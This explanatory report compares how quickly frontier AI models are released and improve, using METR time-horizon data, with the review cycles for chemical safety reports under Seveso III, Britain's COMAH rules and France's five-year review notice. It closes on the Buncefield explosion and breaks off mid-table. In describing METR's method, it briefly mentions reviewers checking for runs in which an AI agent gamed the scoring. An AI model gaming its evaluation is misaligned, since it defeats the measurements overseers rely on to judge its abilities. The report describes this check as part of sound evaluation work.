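# Fast AI model releases and slow reviews of safety plans

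## What safety plans are, and how quickly AI models change

A safety plan describes the hazards of an operator's or developer's activity and how it controls them. Operators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors have long written such plans, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now write them too. They write the plans themselves because they know their own systems best, such as what each tank holds, which alarm closes which valve, or what a model will do when someone asks it for help with an attack. A regulator, or sometimes only the public, then holds them to the plan.

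This works only as long as the plan stays accurate. A chemical company that doubles its storage or switches to a more flammable solvent can still follow every step of a plan that no longer describes its site. A stale plan is one that remains in force although its account of the hazards or safeguards no longer fits the facts. Staleness is harder to spot than a breach. An inspector who compares the site with the plan will catch a missing valve, but will notice a hazard the plan omits only by looking beyond the plan.

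### What keeps a plan current

How outdated a safety plan can get depends largely on how often it must be reviewed, which changes trigger a review, whether changes require approval or only notification, and how long the reviewer takes.

The review interval is the longest a plan may go without a required review. The Seveso III Directive, the EU's law on major chemical hazards, sets it at five years for the most dangerous sites. An interval is easy to enforce because regulators only have to check dates, not judge which changes matter. This also makes it crude, since the interval is the same whether or not the site has changed.

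A change trigger is an event, such as a new process, an accident or a discovery about a known substance, that requires a review or update before the next scheduled one. Triggers work well for changes that nobody can overlook, such as the delivery of a new reactor vessel. But an ability that an AI model has acquired in training may not set off a trigger if nobody has tested for it.

Once a trigger applies, the regime can require either notification, where the operator tells the regulator but need not wait for consent, or approval, where the operator must have consent before making the change. The choice determines who bears the consequences of a slow review. Suppose a regulator needs six months to examine a plan and a developer has a new model ready every eleven weeks. If approval is required, new models wait in a backlog, including any that are safer than the ones they would replace. If only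 notification is required, the developer will have put two more models into use before the regulator finishes reviewing the first, and the public is exposed to any risk the regulator would have found.

Writers on law and technology call the general difficulty the pacing problem. Larry Downes stated it as a law in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". As the gap widens, some hazards are left with outdated rules or none at all.

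Having operators write their own safety plans partly addresses this. The legislature sets the duty once, and the operator updates the plan as the technology changes. But this means the plan, instead of the statute, has to keep up.

### The documents AI companies write

An AI company's main safety plan is its frontier safety framework, which covers all of its most capable models. Frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Companies have revised these frameworks repeatedly.

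A model report accompanies the framework and covers the risks and safeguards of a single model. Developers often publish it as a "system card" or "model card". It becomes outdated when the developer changes the model, or when users find something in the model that the testers missed. A framework has to outlast individual models, so it usually becomes outdated when a new model has abilities that its writers did not foresee.

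### How often new models appear

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, keeps a dated log of the models it has measured. The log, part of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers the three largest American developers and is the source of the dates below up to May 2026. METR lists a model only when it has a measurement it trusts, so a model can appear in the log weeks or more after its launch.

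The later dates are launch dates. Anthropic's dates come from its *Claude Fable* page for Fable 5, its *Release notes* (2026) for Fable 5.1, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) for the most recent launch. Anthropic (2026) launched the smaller Sonnet 5.5 in between. The date for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies OpenAI's notices.

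In the last column, "generation" means a new whole number in the model's name, and "update" means a later release under the same whole number.

| Developer | Model | Date | Date marks | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 April 2025 | METR entry | update |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 August 2025 | METR entry | update |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2025 | METR entry | update |
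| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | METR entry | update |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | METR entry | update |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | METR entry | new class, no number |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | launch | generation |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | launch | update |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | launch | update, cheaper model |
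| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | launch | update |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | METR entry | separate series |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 6 August 2025 | METR entry | generation |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR entry | update |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | METR entry | update |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 February 2026 | METR entry | update |
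| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 10 April 2026 | METR entry | update |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 18 November 2026 | launch (API) | update |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 February 2026 | METR entry | generation |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 April 2026 | METR entry | update |

The median gap between METR's entries is 77 days for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has only one gap, of 71 days, which is not enough to show a trend.

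Launch dates show similar gaps. Anthropic's three Fable launches came 84 and 69 days apart. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, put the time between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at two and a half months (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two months after GPT-5.5, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. If anything, 77 days is too long, because METR's log had no measurements for some models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

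However, the number of releases overstates how often the hazard changes. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-5.2 Instant to give it a more measured tone, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a similar update in May that made GPT-5.5 Instant's answers easier to read. Neither update seems to be a reason to reopen a safety plan. Sonnet 5.5 is a faster and cheaper companion to a model that Anthropic already sold, and Fable and Mythos are two names for the same underlying model.

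Whole-number generations are much rarer. METR had listed a Claude 4 model by August 2025, and the fifth generation began ten months later with Fable 5. METR also logged GPT-5 in August 2025, and a year later OpenAI was still adding models numbered 5.6 to its *Changelog* (2026).

A regulator cannot simply tie its change trigger to a new generation of models, because companies define "generation" differently. Anthropic treats Fable 5 as the start of a generation and Fable 5.2 as an upgrade within it, whereas OpenAI announced with GPT-5.6 that the full number, including the decimal, marks the generation. Decimal steps can also bring large changes. Cotra reports that, by METR's measure, Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours, while Opus 4.6 could complete about half of those that take about twelve hours. A trigger tied to whole numbers would have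 missed that jump, and one tied to every release would fire even if only the model's tone had changed. It would be better to tie the trigger to what the model can do, if someone can measure that in time.

### How quickly capabilities grow

Those hours are time horizons, a measure that Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

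To find it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate where METR lacks reliable human times. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. Last, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the model's time horizon and *b* a number for how steeply success falls off, the chance of success is

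p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

which equals one half when *t* = *h*. The curve smooths over a good deal of unevenness. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. The whole exercise takes METR at least one to two weeks per model, a fair slice of the eleven weeks before the next one.

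The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth has sped up. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, and about 131 days from 2023 onward. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), on tasks drawn largely from software work. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

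With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in *m* months:

| Time elapsed | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold |
| 77 days (median gap between METR entries) | 1.6-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold |
| 5 years | 100,000-fold |

The last row illustrates the mismatch between a five-year review interval and the current pace of AI development. It is not a forecast, because a task 100,000 times as long as 27 hours would take one person more than a thousand working years, and no one could set or time such a task.

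The figure is also extremely sensitive to the doubling time. At the older rate of seven months, growth over five years would be about 380-fold. Even a 10 per cent error in the 3.6-month estimate could put the five-year result anywhere from roughly 36,000-fold to 375,000-fold. The growth rate may also change. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, already put growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure does not yet show a slowdown.

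The arithmetic is more reliable for a plan reviewed every year or every six months, since the trend needs to hold only for that long. The doubling time looks fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and Cotra gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. A regulator could rely on the doubling time with some confidence, but should hesitate to set a legal threshold at a specific horizon, such as 20 hours.

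A tenfold rise is hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each added unit is an equal improvement, so a steep curve may partly reflect the choice of axis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's axis on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found a distortion. Tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was far easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises nearly in line with the logarithm of human time. The distortion therefore affects the early part of the curve more than the recent doublings.

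Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises an objection that matters more for safety plans. Naam compared projections on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that at 80 per cent success the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In practice, then, reviewers may well see change slower than tenfold a year, though how much slower is uncertain and could differ a lot between kinds of work.

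Above all, a time horizon does not measure danger. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it is a poor guide to, for example, how much a model could help with biological weapons. It also doesn't account for safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same underlying abilities, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone behind strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and requires organisations to apply for access to Mythos. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it arranged for a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer queries on some sensitive topics. If those safeguards failed, the hazard would change immediately without any change in the time horizon.

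## The Seveso III Directive: five-year reviews and updates after modifications

Chemical sites change much more slowly than AI models, but their safety plans can also become outdated. The Seveso III Directive, formally *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), contains the EU's rules for keeping these plans current. It is named after Seveso, a town near Milan where an accident released toxic chemicals in 1976. Member states must write the directive's requirements into their own laws, so the details vary by country. Britain did this in its Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015, which it has kept since leaving the EU.

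The Directive applies to sites, such as refineries, fuel depots and chemical works, that may hold more than certain quantities of dangerous substances. Only sites above a second, higher limit, called upper-tier establishments, need a safety report.

### What a safety report must demonstrate

Under Article 10, the operator of an upper-tier establishment must use the report to demonstrate that it has:

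- a policy for preventing major accidents, and a management system that puts the policy into effect
- identified the major-accident hazards and the possible accident scenarios, and taken the measures needed to prevent accidents and limit the harm
- built enough safety and reliability into the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the equipment involved
- drawn up emergency plans for the site itself, and supplied the information that the authorities need for a plan covering the area outside

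The report must also tell the competent authority enough to decide whether new housing or businesses can go up nearby.

An operator who describes a safety measure, such as the alarms on a tank, must also demonstrate that it is good enough. In Ireland, the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) allows inspectors to reject a report over a single serious gap, such as using the wrong information to model an accident, if the operator does not fix it when asked.

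Much of the report depends on its list of accident scenarios. If the operator misses one, as happened before the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, nobody will design the equipment or emergency plans for it.

### When the operator must review the report

Article 10(5) requires the operator to review the safety report at least every five years and update it "where necessary", so an operator who finds that everything still holds can leave the report as it is. Beals (2004), in *COMAH Competent Authority Strategy for COMAH Regulation 8*, found that many British operators wrongly thought they had to resubmit the whole report every five years. Beals, an inspector at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, was writing about an earlier version of the COMAH Regulations with the same interval.

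A major accident at the site requires an earlier review, and so does new knowledge, which includes new facts, new safety technology, lessons from accidents and near misses, and better ways of assessing hazards. The operator can start a review based on new knowledge itself, or the authority can request one. After either kind of review, the operator must send any updated parts to the authority without delay.

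Under the knowledge trigger, an accident at one site can justify a review at another. Suppose a valve fails and causes a fire at a plant in Spain. For a Polish operator that uses the same valve, the findings may be new facts that justify a review, even though it has had no accident of its own. This works only if the findings reach Poland and someone there recognises the valve. Beals therefore expected operators to have a system for gathering such news and expected the authority to help spread it.

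### Changes to the site itself

Article 11 of *Directive 2012/18/EU* covers planned changes that could significantly affect major-accident hazards or move a site from one tier to the other. The changes may be to the site, an installation, a storage facility or a process, or to the type, physical form or quantity of the dangerous substances.

The operator must then review the safety report, its accident prevention policy, its management system and the basic information it has filed about the site. It must update them where necessary and give the authority the details of the updates before making the modification.

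Article 11 requires notification rather than approval, as those terms were used earlier. The operator does not have to wait for an answer or give a minimum period of notice. The operator is also the first to judge whether a change is significant. The Directive does not define "significant", whereas American nuclear rules give operators a list of criteria for sorting changes. An operator who wrongly decides that a change is insignificant will not notify the authority, which may not find out until an inspector visits.

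Britain's version is regulation 10 of the COMAH Regulations, headed *Review of safety reports*. It follows the Directive closely but adds some duties.

| Event | Seveso III Directive | Britain's regulation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Five years pass | Review, and update if necessary | Same, usually counted from the date the operator last sent the report |
| Major accident at the site | Review, and update if necessary | Same |
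| New facts or knowledge | Review if they justify it | Same |
| Significant modification | Review, and inform the authority of updates before the change | Review, and send the revised parts before the change |
| Significant change to the safety management system | No separate trigger | Review after the change |
| Review leads to no revision | No explicit duty to report this | Inform the authority in writing without delay |

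Under the Directive alone, an authority that hears nothing cannot tell whether the operator reviewed the report and found it accurate or forgot to review it. In Britain, as the last row shows, the authority should receive a letter after each review, whether or not the report changed.

The management-system trigger covers changes that aren't visible from outside the site, such as handing maintenance to a contractor or leaving fewer people on the night shift. These changes can matter as much as a new reactor, but regulation 10 requires the review only after the operator has made them. An operator must therefore review its report before it installs a large new tank, but can wait until after it has halved its tank maintenance team.

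### What the authority must do, and by when

Article 10(6) requires the authority to examine a new safety report, or one that the operator has updated under Article 10(5), and send the operator its conclusions "within a reasonable period". The Directive does not say how long that is. Article 10(6) does not mention updates made under Article 11, so its text does not oblige the authority to reach a conclusion on a modification before the operator goes ahead with it.

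National authorities have set their own time limits. In *Understanding COMAH*, HSE's 2015 guidance for operators, the British authority says it will send its conclusions on a revised report within four months, or six if the changes are more significant, and on an entirely new report within twelve. It also offers a meeting at least six months before a five-year revision is due, so that the inspector can point out old problems before the operator finishes writing.

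The Irish authority aims to finish reviewing a report in four months. If something is missing, the operator gets one chance to supply it, normally within a month, and the authority then has two more months to decide. A case can therefore take seven months. If the report still fails, the operator has to submit a new one and start again.

Even favourable conclusions do not amount to approval of a safety report. *Evolution des pratiques de contrôle des études de dangers et documents apparentés* (2019), a set of slides on the French system by the Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire, states that examining a report does not validate it. Responsibility stays with the operator. The ministry wanted its inspectors to spend more time checking on site whether operators keep the promises in their reports, and HSE likewise prefers site visits to long assessments in the office. But these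 visits are unlikely to reveal a hazard that the report omits.

The authority's strongest power is to stop a site from operating. Article 19 requires the state to prohibit operation if the operator's measures for preventing or limiting major accidents are seriously deficient. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* describes the same duty. A prohibition can keep a new plant from opening or shut down one that is already running. Because the test applies to the measures themselves, an out-of-date report would not justify a prohibition unless the safeguards were also seriously deficient.

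Some countries go further and require approval at certain points. In Ireland, an operator may not begin construction, start operating or raise its stocks to upper-tier levels until the authority has reached a positive conclusion on the safety report.

### The French review notice

The Directive does not specify how an operator should conduct a five-year review. Until 2017, French operators revised the safety report at each review. The Ministère de l'Environnement's *Avis du 8 février 2017 relatif au réexamen quinquennal* (2017) replaced this with a "review notice", in which the operator works through 11 points and then decides whether the report needs revising. The examples below come mostly from the ministry's 2019 slides and from *The Periodical Review of Safety Report in France for Upper-tier Seveso Establishments* (2022) by Tillier, Bolvin and Vallée, who work at Ineris, the French national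 institute for industrial environment and risks.

| Point | What the operator checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional standards of good practice | An industry association publishes a new method for assessing floods |
| 2 | New safety technology | A sensor with a faster response comes onto the market |
| 3 | Scientific knowledge of substances and accidents | Nitric acid gets a new classification as toxic |
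| 4 | New regulations and orders for the site | The authority lowers the permitted storage |
| 5 | Faults found by inspectors or internal checks, and how well the response worked | An inspector finds that the operator has skipped a test |
| 6 | Condition of ageing equipment | Checks reveal a new form of corrosion |
| 7 | Modifications that affect accident scenarios | The operator has moved several pipes since the last revision |
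| 8 | Failures of safety measures, and accidents and near misses at the site, in the company and in the sector | A similar plant has an accident that the report does not include |
| 9 | Lessons from emergency exercises | Firefighters take longer than planned to reach a tank |
| 10 | Surroundings | A developer builds houses within reach of a possible explosion |
| 11 | The risk analysis, in light of the other ten | The operator raises the estimated likelihood of a leak |

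Points 5 and 9 draw on material that French safety reports do not normally contain. Point 10 covers the site's surroundings, which most operators don't control. An unchanged site can become more dangerous because more people now live beside it.

After the 11 points, the operator has to answer three questions. Are the safety measures still adequate, or should the operator add new ones that are worth their cost? Are the report's conclusions still valid? And is the site still compatible with its surroundings?

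If the answers are all favourable, the operator sends only the notice or adds a light update, such as corrected diagrams and descriptions. If any answer is unfavourable, the operator must revise the report, either in whole or only for the affected installations. The authority examines a revised report more fully and may impose new requirements on the site.

The operator's decision therefore determines how closely the authority will look. The operator has an incentive to find no problems, since a notice runs to a few dozen pages and a full report to a few hundred. But the authority reads the notice and can demand a revision if it disagrees. In southern France, the regional inspectorate, DREAL PACA, warned in its *Notice de réexamen des études de dangers* (2021) that it would write to operators whose notices fell short, and that copying a list of accidents from the national database would not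 count as an analysis.

The ministry also tried to keep trivial developments from triggering a revision. A refinement to the modelling software does not necessarily require one, but a discovery that the old models had badly underestimated how far a toxic cloud travels would, if it substantially changed the distances in the report. Distinguishing an AI release that only changes a model's tone from one that adds new abilities is a similar problem, although a chemical operator usually has published science to go by.

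France tightened the system after the 2019 accident at the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen. Operators must now rank the available safety technologies by cost and benefit and say which they will install and when. Notices written since 2021 must also list the substances a fire could release in its smoke, so that emergency services can judge how toxic the smoke might be.

### How minor changes add up

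Tillier and colleagues consider point 7 and the search for better safety technology the two most important points in the notice. In France, a major modification requires a new safety report, while for a minor one the operator only has to inform the authority. A site may make dozens of minor modifications over five years without anyone looking at them together.

Suppose an operator treats a change as minor if it raises the expected frequency of serious fires by less than 10 per cent. Over five years, the operator makes six changes that each raise the frequency by 9 per cent. If the effects multiply, the expected frequency rises by 68 per cent in total (1.09^6 ≈ 1.68), even though each change counted as minor.

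Changes can also interact in ways that multiplication doesn't capture. An operator might remove a wall to let lorries through, and a year later move a drum store to a spot 20 metres away. Each change may be harmless alone, but together they could let a fire in one building spread to the next. The ministry's slides specifically mention such chain reactions, or domino effects, as something to look for under point 7.

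If an operator compares the site only with its state just before each change, every step looks small. The French notice instead covers all modifications since the last revision of the report, which makes gradual drift visible. British guidance was similar. According to Beals, trivial changes were unlikely to justify a review unless their cumulative effect was significant, and the five-year review was a "back-stop" for catching those that added up.

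Even with a five-year review, the effects of several changes may be added up late. If the sixth change in the example came in year three, the report could understate the risk for another two years before anyone had to reassess it. AI models often improve through a series of decimal releases, so a model could likewise change a great deal without any one release seeming to call for a new assessment. This would be less likely if developers compared each model with the last one fully assessed, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

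### No explicit duty to redo the risk analysis

Tillier and colleagues think the notice is an improvement overall, but they see a gap in both it and the older method of revising the whole report, because French law does not explicitly oblige operators to redo their risk analysis. By this they mean that a working group would go back through the tables or "bow tie" diagrams, which trace the path from causes to accident to harm and mark the safety measures along it. The group would ask whether each event, cause and measure is still realistic and whether anything is missing.

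Point 11 concerns the risk analysis but does little to fill this gap, because the ministry's slides describe it mainly as a summary of the findings from the other ten points, followed by a new rating for the accidents affected. DREAL PACA likewise told operators to manage the review "by differences" from the reference report. This saves everyone from rereading hundreds of unchanged pages, but if the reference report left out a hazard, the review starts from the same incomplete list.

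Point 8 is a partial remedy because it requires the operator to look for accidents at similar sites that its own report does not cover. That helps only once an accident or near miss has happened somewhere. To find a hazard before then, someone has to re-examine the equipment and ask what could go wrong.

The argument against requiring a new analysis is that safety departments are often overloaded, and analysing a large site could occupy a working group for a long time. Tillier and colleagues accept that the process is slow but don't regard the time as wasted, since participants learn what each safety device is for. They recommend a new analysis at least every five years, and preferably an update with each change to the site. I find their case persuasive for sites with complicated processes, but less so for a simple depot that has stored the same fuel in the same tanks for a decade.

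### An example: a new tank in year two

Suppose the operator of a British upper-tier plant submitted its safety report two years ago and now wants to add a second tank for 1,000 tonnes of flammable solvent, 40 metres from the site fence. A fire there could injure people outside the site, so the modification could have significant consequences.

Before installing the tank, the operator must review its safety report. It would probably add a scenario for a fire at the new tank, recalculate how far the heat could reach, and check that there is enough water to fight two tank fires at once. It must then send the revised parts to the authority. Regulation 10 doesn't specify how far in advance, so under that rule the operator could send them the day before starting work. If the authority found the safety measures seriously deficient, it would have to prohibit operation.

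Other laws may still make the operator wait. British sites need a separate hazardous substances consent from the local planning authority to store controlled substances. In a government review, BIS's *Review of Enforcement in the Chemicals Industry (COMAH)* (2013), companies said that getting this consent could take six to 12 months or longer. In France, the operator would need a new environmental authorisation if the tank counted as a "substantial" modification. If it was only "notable", the operator would have to inform the prefect, the state's local representative, under a procedure separate from the five-year review.

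In year three, a similar tank at another company's site nearly overflows because of a faulty gauge. If the plant uses the same gauge, this is a new fact that may justify another review. The operator would send any revision without delay, but would not have to shut down the tank while preparing it.

The five-year review is then due in year five, unless the operator has already reviewed the whole report. Beals explained that a review prompted by a change, such as the new tank, would restart the five-year period only if it covered the whole report. France counts the five years from the latest version of the report, and if a large site has split its report into parts, each part has its own five-year period.

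Now suppose the new tank holds only five tonnes and stands in the middle of the site. The operator could reasonably decide that it makes no significant difference, in which case Article 11 does not apply. The tank might then be missing from the safety report for three years, until the operator considers it in year five with the other small changes.

### How well the timetable is kept

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers 2019 to 2022. In 2022 the Directive applied to 11,059 sites in the EU, and about 43 per cent of them (some 4,750) were upper-tier.

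Authorities inspected an average of 65 per cent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69 per cent in the previous four years. The Directive allows longer gaps between inspections under a programme based on a systematic appraisal of each site's hazards, and the Commission reports that the remaining sites came under such programmes.

The figure for external emergency plans, which cover the area around a site, is more worrying. The Directive requires these plans to be tested at least every three years, but in 2022, 21 per cent had gone longer without a test. Member states mostly blamed the pandemic, though some cited a lack of staff or money, or said they had not received the information they needed.

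Authorities rarely prohibit sites from operating. Nine member states did so over the four years, at 67 sites in total, or 0.6 per cent of all sites.

The Commission gives no figures for overdue safety reports or for how long authorities take to assess the reports they receive. It is therefore unclear how many reports in the EU have gone more than five years without a review, which is surprising given how much the system depends on this interval.

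Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) aims to complete 75 per cent of its safety report assessments within the agreed time. In the first quarter of 2025–26, it met that deadline for 46 of the 52 assessments due, or 88 per cent. The figure covers offshore and gas operations as well as chemical sites, and it measures only the regulator's timeliness, not the operators'.

There is less evidence on whether operators revise their safety reports when a change requires it, and it comes from the early years of the British regime. Beals reported in 2004 that HSE and its partner agencies had received far fewer revisions prompted by changes than they expected. Beals thought operators were probably still reviewing the risks of individual changes but not adding the results to their safety reports. Many were busy with their first reports under the new rules, and some may not have understood how significant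 a change had to be to require a revision.

The regulator's long-term answer was a "living safety report", which the operator would revise whenever something changed. Beals worried that constant revision could become a bureaucratic exercise with little benefit to safety, and suggested making a check of the safety report part of the process operators already use to approve changes on site. An engineer proposing a new pump would have to say whether the report also needed to change. Eighteen years later, Tillier and colleagues were still recommending much the same for France, where they thought continuous updating would work better than a review every five years.

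## The Buncefield explosion: a hazard missing from the assumptions

Britain already required safety reports to be reviewed every five years, and updated after significant modifications, when the Buncefield fuel depot exploded on 11 December 2005. The depot stood next to an industrial estate in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London, and handled about 8 per cent of the country's oil supplies. Three companies had sites at the depot, and the accident started on the one belonging to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture between Total and Chevron.

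Investigators found that conditions on the site differed greatly from those described in its safety report. They also found that neither the industry nor the regulators had considered a huge explosion at a tank farm credible. Updating the safety report as the site changed would have fixed the first problem but not the second.

### How the tank overflowed

HSE and the Environment Agency, the joint Competent Authority for such sites in England, reconstructed the night in *Buncefield* (2011). On the Saturday evening, petrol from a pipeline began filling Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. At 3.05 the next morning the tank's level gauge stuck. The reading in the control room stopped rising, so the three alarms that relied on the gauge stayed silent while petrol kept flowing in. A separate high-level switch should have sounded a final alarm and closed the pipeline valves, but it was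 not working. By 5.37 petrol was spilling out of vents in the tank roof.

The petrol broke into droplets as it fell, which helped it evaporate. There was no wind, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. At 6.01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and fire injured 43 people and engulfed more than 20 tanks. Nobody died. About 16,500 people worked on the estate next door, but few of them were there at six on a Sunday morning.

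### Drift between reviews

HOSL's terminal was handling four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s. Much of the increase came in 2002, when the neighbouring Shell terminal closed and HOSL absorbed its business. A regulator could easily miss this kind of growth, because the consent to store fuel and the planning distances around the depot both depended on the maximum quantity on site, which can stay the same even when four times as much fuel passes through the tanks.

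The extra traffic left less spare room in the tanks. Supervisors diverted deliveries from one tank to another to prevent overfilling, and sometimes let the level rise past the second or even the third alarm. They worked 12-hour shifts, and overtime could bring their week to 84 hours. They had little control over two of the three pipelines, and shortly before the explosion the flow in one of them rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

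Meanwhile, the equipment was getting less reliable. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times between the end of August and the accident. Supervisors often freed it themselves but did not record the failures in the defect log, so the operations manager didn't know how often it stuck.

The high-level switch was a newer problem. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the old one on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use and contractors did not fit a replacement until 1 July. The new switch had a test lever that a padlock was supposed to hold horizontal. If the lever dropped, it disabled the switch. The contractors apparently took the padlock for an anti-tampering device and left it off.

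HOSL should have assessed the replacement before making it, through the management-of-change process that its own safety report required for critical equipment. The process would have required someone to ask how the new switch differed from the old one and whether staff needed to test it differently, which were the right questions to ask about the padlock. But nobody went through the process, perhaps because swapping one switch for another seemed like a minor change.

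A rough calculation with invented figures combines the busier tanks with the disabled switch. Suppose a depot fills a tank 100 times a year, the gauge sticks unnoticed on one filling in 1,000, and the switch fails one time in 100. The tank would overflow about once in 1,000 years. With four times as many fillings, it would overflow about once in 250 years, and with the switch also disabled, about once in two and a half years. Both kinds of change occurred at Buncefield, and neither added any fuel to the site's permitted stock.

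The explosion happened before the first five-year review was due, so the review could not have caught any of this. According to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident 11 December 2005* (2008), HOSL's site became an upper-tier establishment only in July 2002, when the rules changed, and its first safety report was due a year later. If HOSL met that deadline, the first five-year review would have been due in 2008. The new switch arrived one year into that interval, and the explosion happened about a year and a half later.

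An earlier review would not necessarily have helped, because parts of the report had never been accurate. A contractor wrote the report, and HOSL's board, which met twice a year and had no employees under it, did not scrutinise it. The Competent Authority called some aspects "aspirational". One was the claim that the operator had critically reviewed its list of safety-critical parts, when the list had no real rationale. Independent auditors checked only whether management systems existed, not whether anyone used them.

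Five companies were convicted over the accident. HOSL was convicted under the COMAH Regulations of failing to take all the measures necessary to prevent a major accident, not of having an inaccurate safety report.

### What is known about the safety report

The main accounts of the accident do not quote HOSL's safety report on vapour cloud explosions. The closest evidence is a footnote in the 2006 initial report of the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, the independent panel that supervised the investigation. According to the footnote, the authority and the site operators had considered a flammable cloud forming where road tankers were loaded, but not among the storage tanks. They judged that such a cloud would be less dangerous to people outside the depot than a large pool fire, in which spilled fuel burns on the ground. HOSL's safety report probably took the same view, though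 this is an inference from the footnote.

It is also unclear when HOSL submitted the report, because the Board gave the July 2003 deadline but no date of receipt. The Board found that the authority had not finished assessing HOSL's report when the depot exploded, though it had finished assessing those of the two neighbouring operators. One of them, BP, had joined the upper tier at the same time as HOSL, so the new rules alone do not explain the delay.

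If HOSL submitted its report on time, the authority had held it for 29 months, compared with the 12 months that HSE now allows itself for an entirely new report. *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion* (2018), a set of workshop notes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts the delay at "2+ (?) years" (question mark in the original). The participants wondered whether HSE had too few staff, set very high standards or had other priorities, but did not settle on an answer.

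The Board also examined how HSE and the Environment Agency had regulated the site, and its 77-page report, with 38 recommendations, may contain more information. The report was still unpublished in May 2011, when Roy Tozer, a lawyer who had represented Total, argued for its release at a conference covered in SHP's *SHE11* (2011). Total had an obvious interest in drawing attention to the regulators, but Tozer's argument was fair because other operators and the public had reason to want to know how the regulators had performed. HSE's *Buncefield response* page now lists the report as available from the National Archives.

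A completed assessment might have exposed some of the weaknesses. HOSL claimed in its report that the walls around its tanks met industry codes, but many of their joints were neither watertight nor fire-resistant. An assessor who asked to see the detailed design could have discovered this, and better walls would have reduced the pollution. An assessor would have been much less likely to add the vapour cloud explosion, because the authority shared the operator's assumption.

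### Why planners expected a pool fire

That assumption is easiest to follow in the consultation distance, the zone around the depot where local planners had to ask HSE about new developments. The Board recorded that HSE calculated the distance several times.

| Year | Distance from the site | Assumed accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 250 metres (a standard figure) | Fire inside the wall around a tank |
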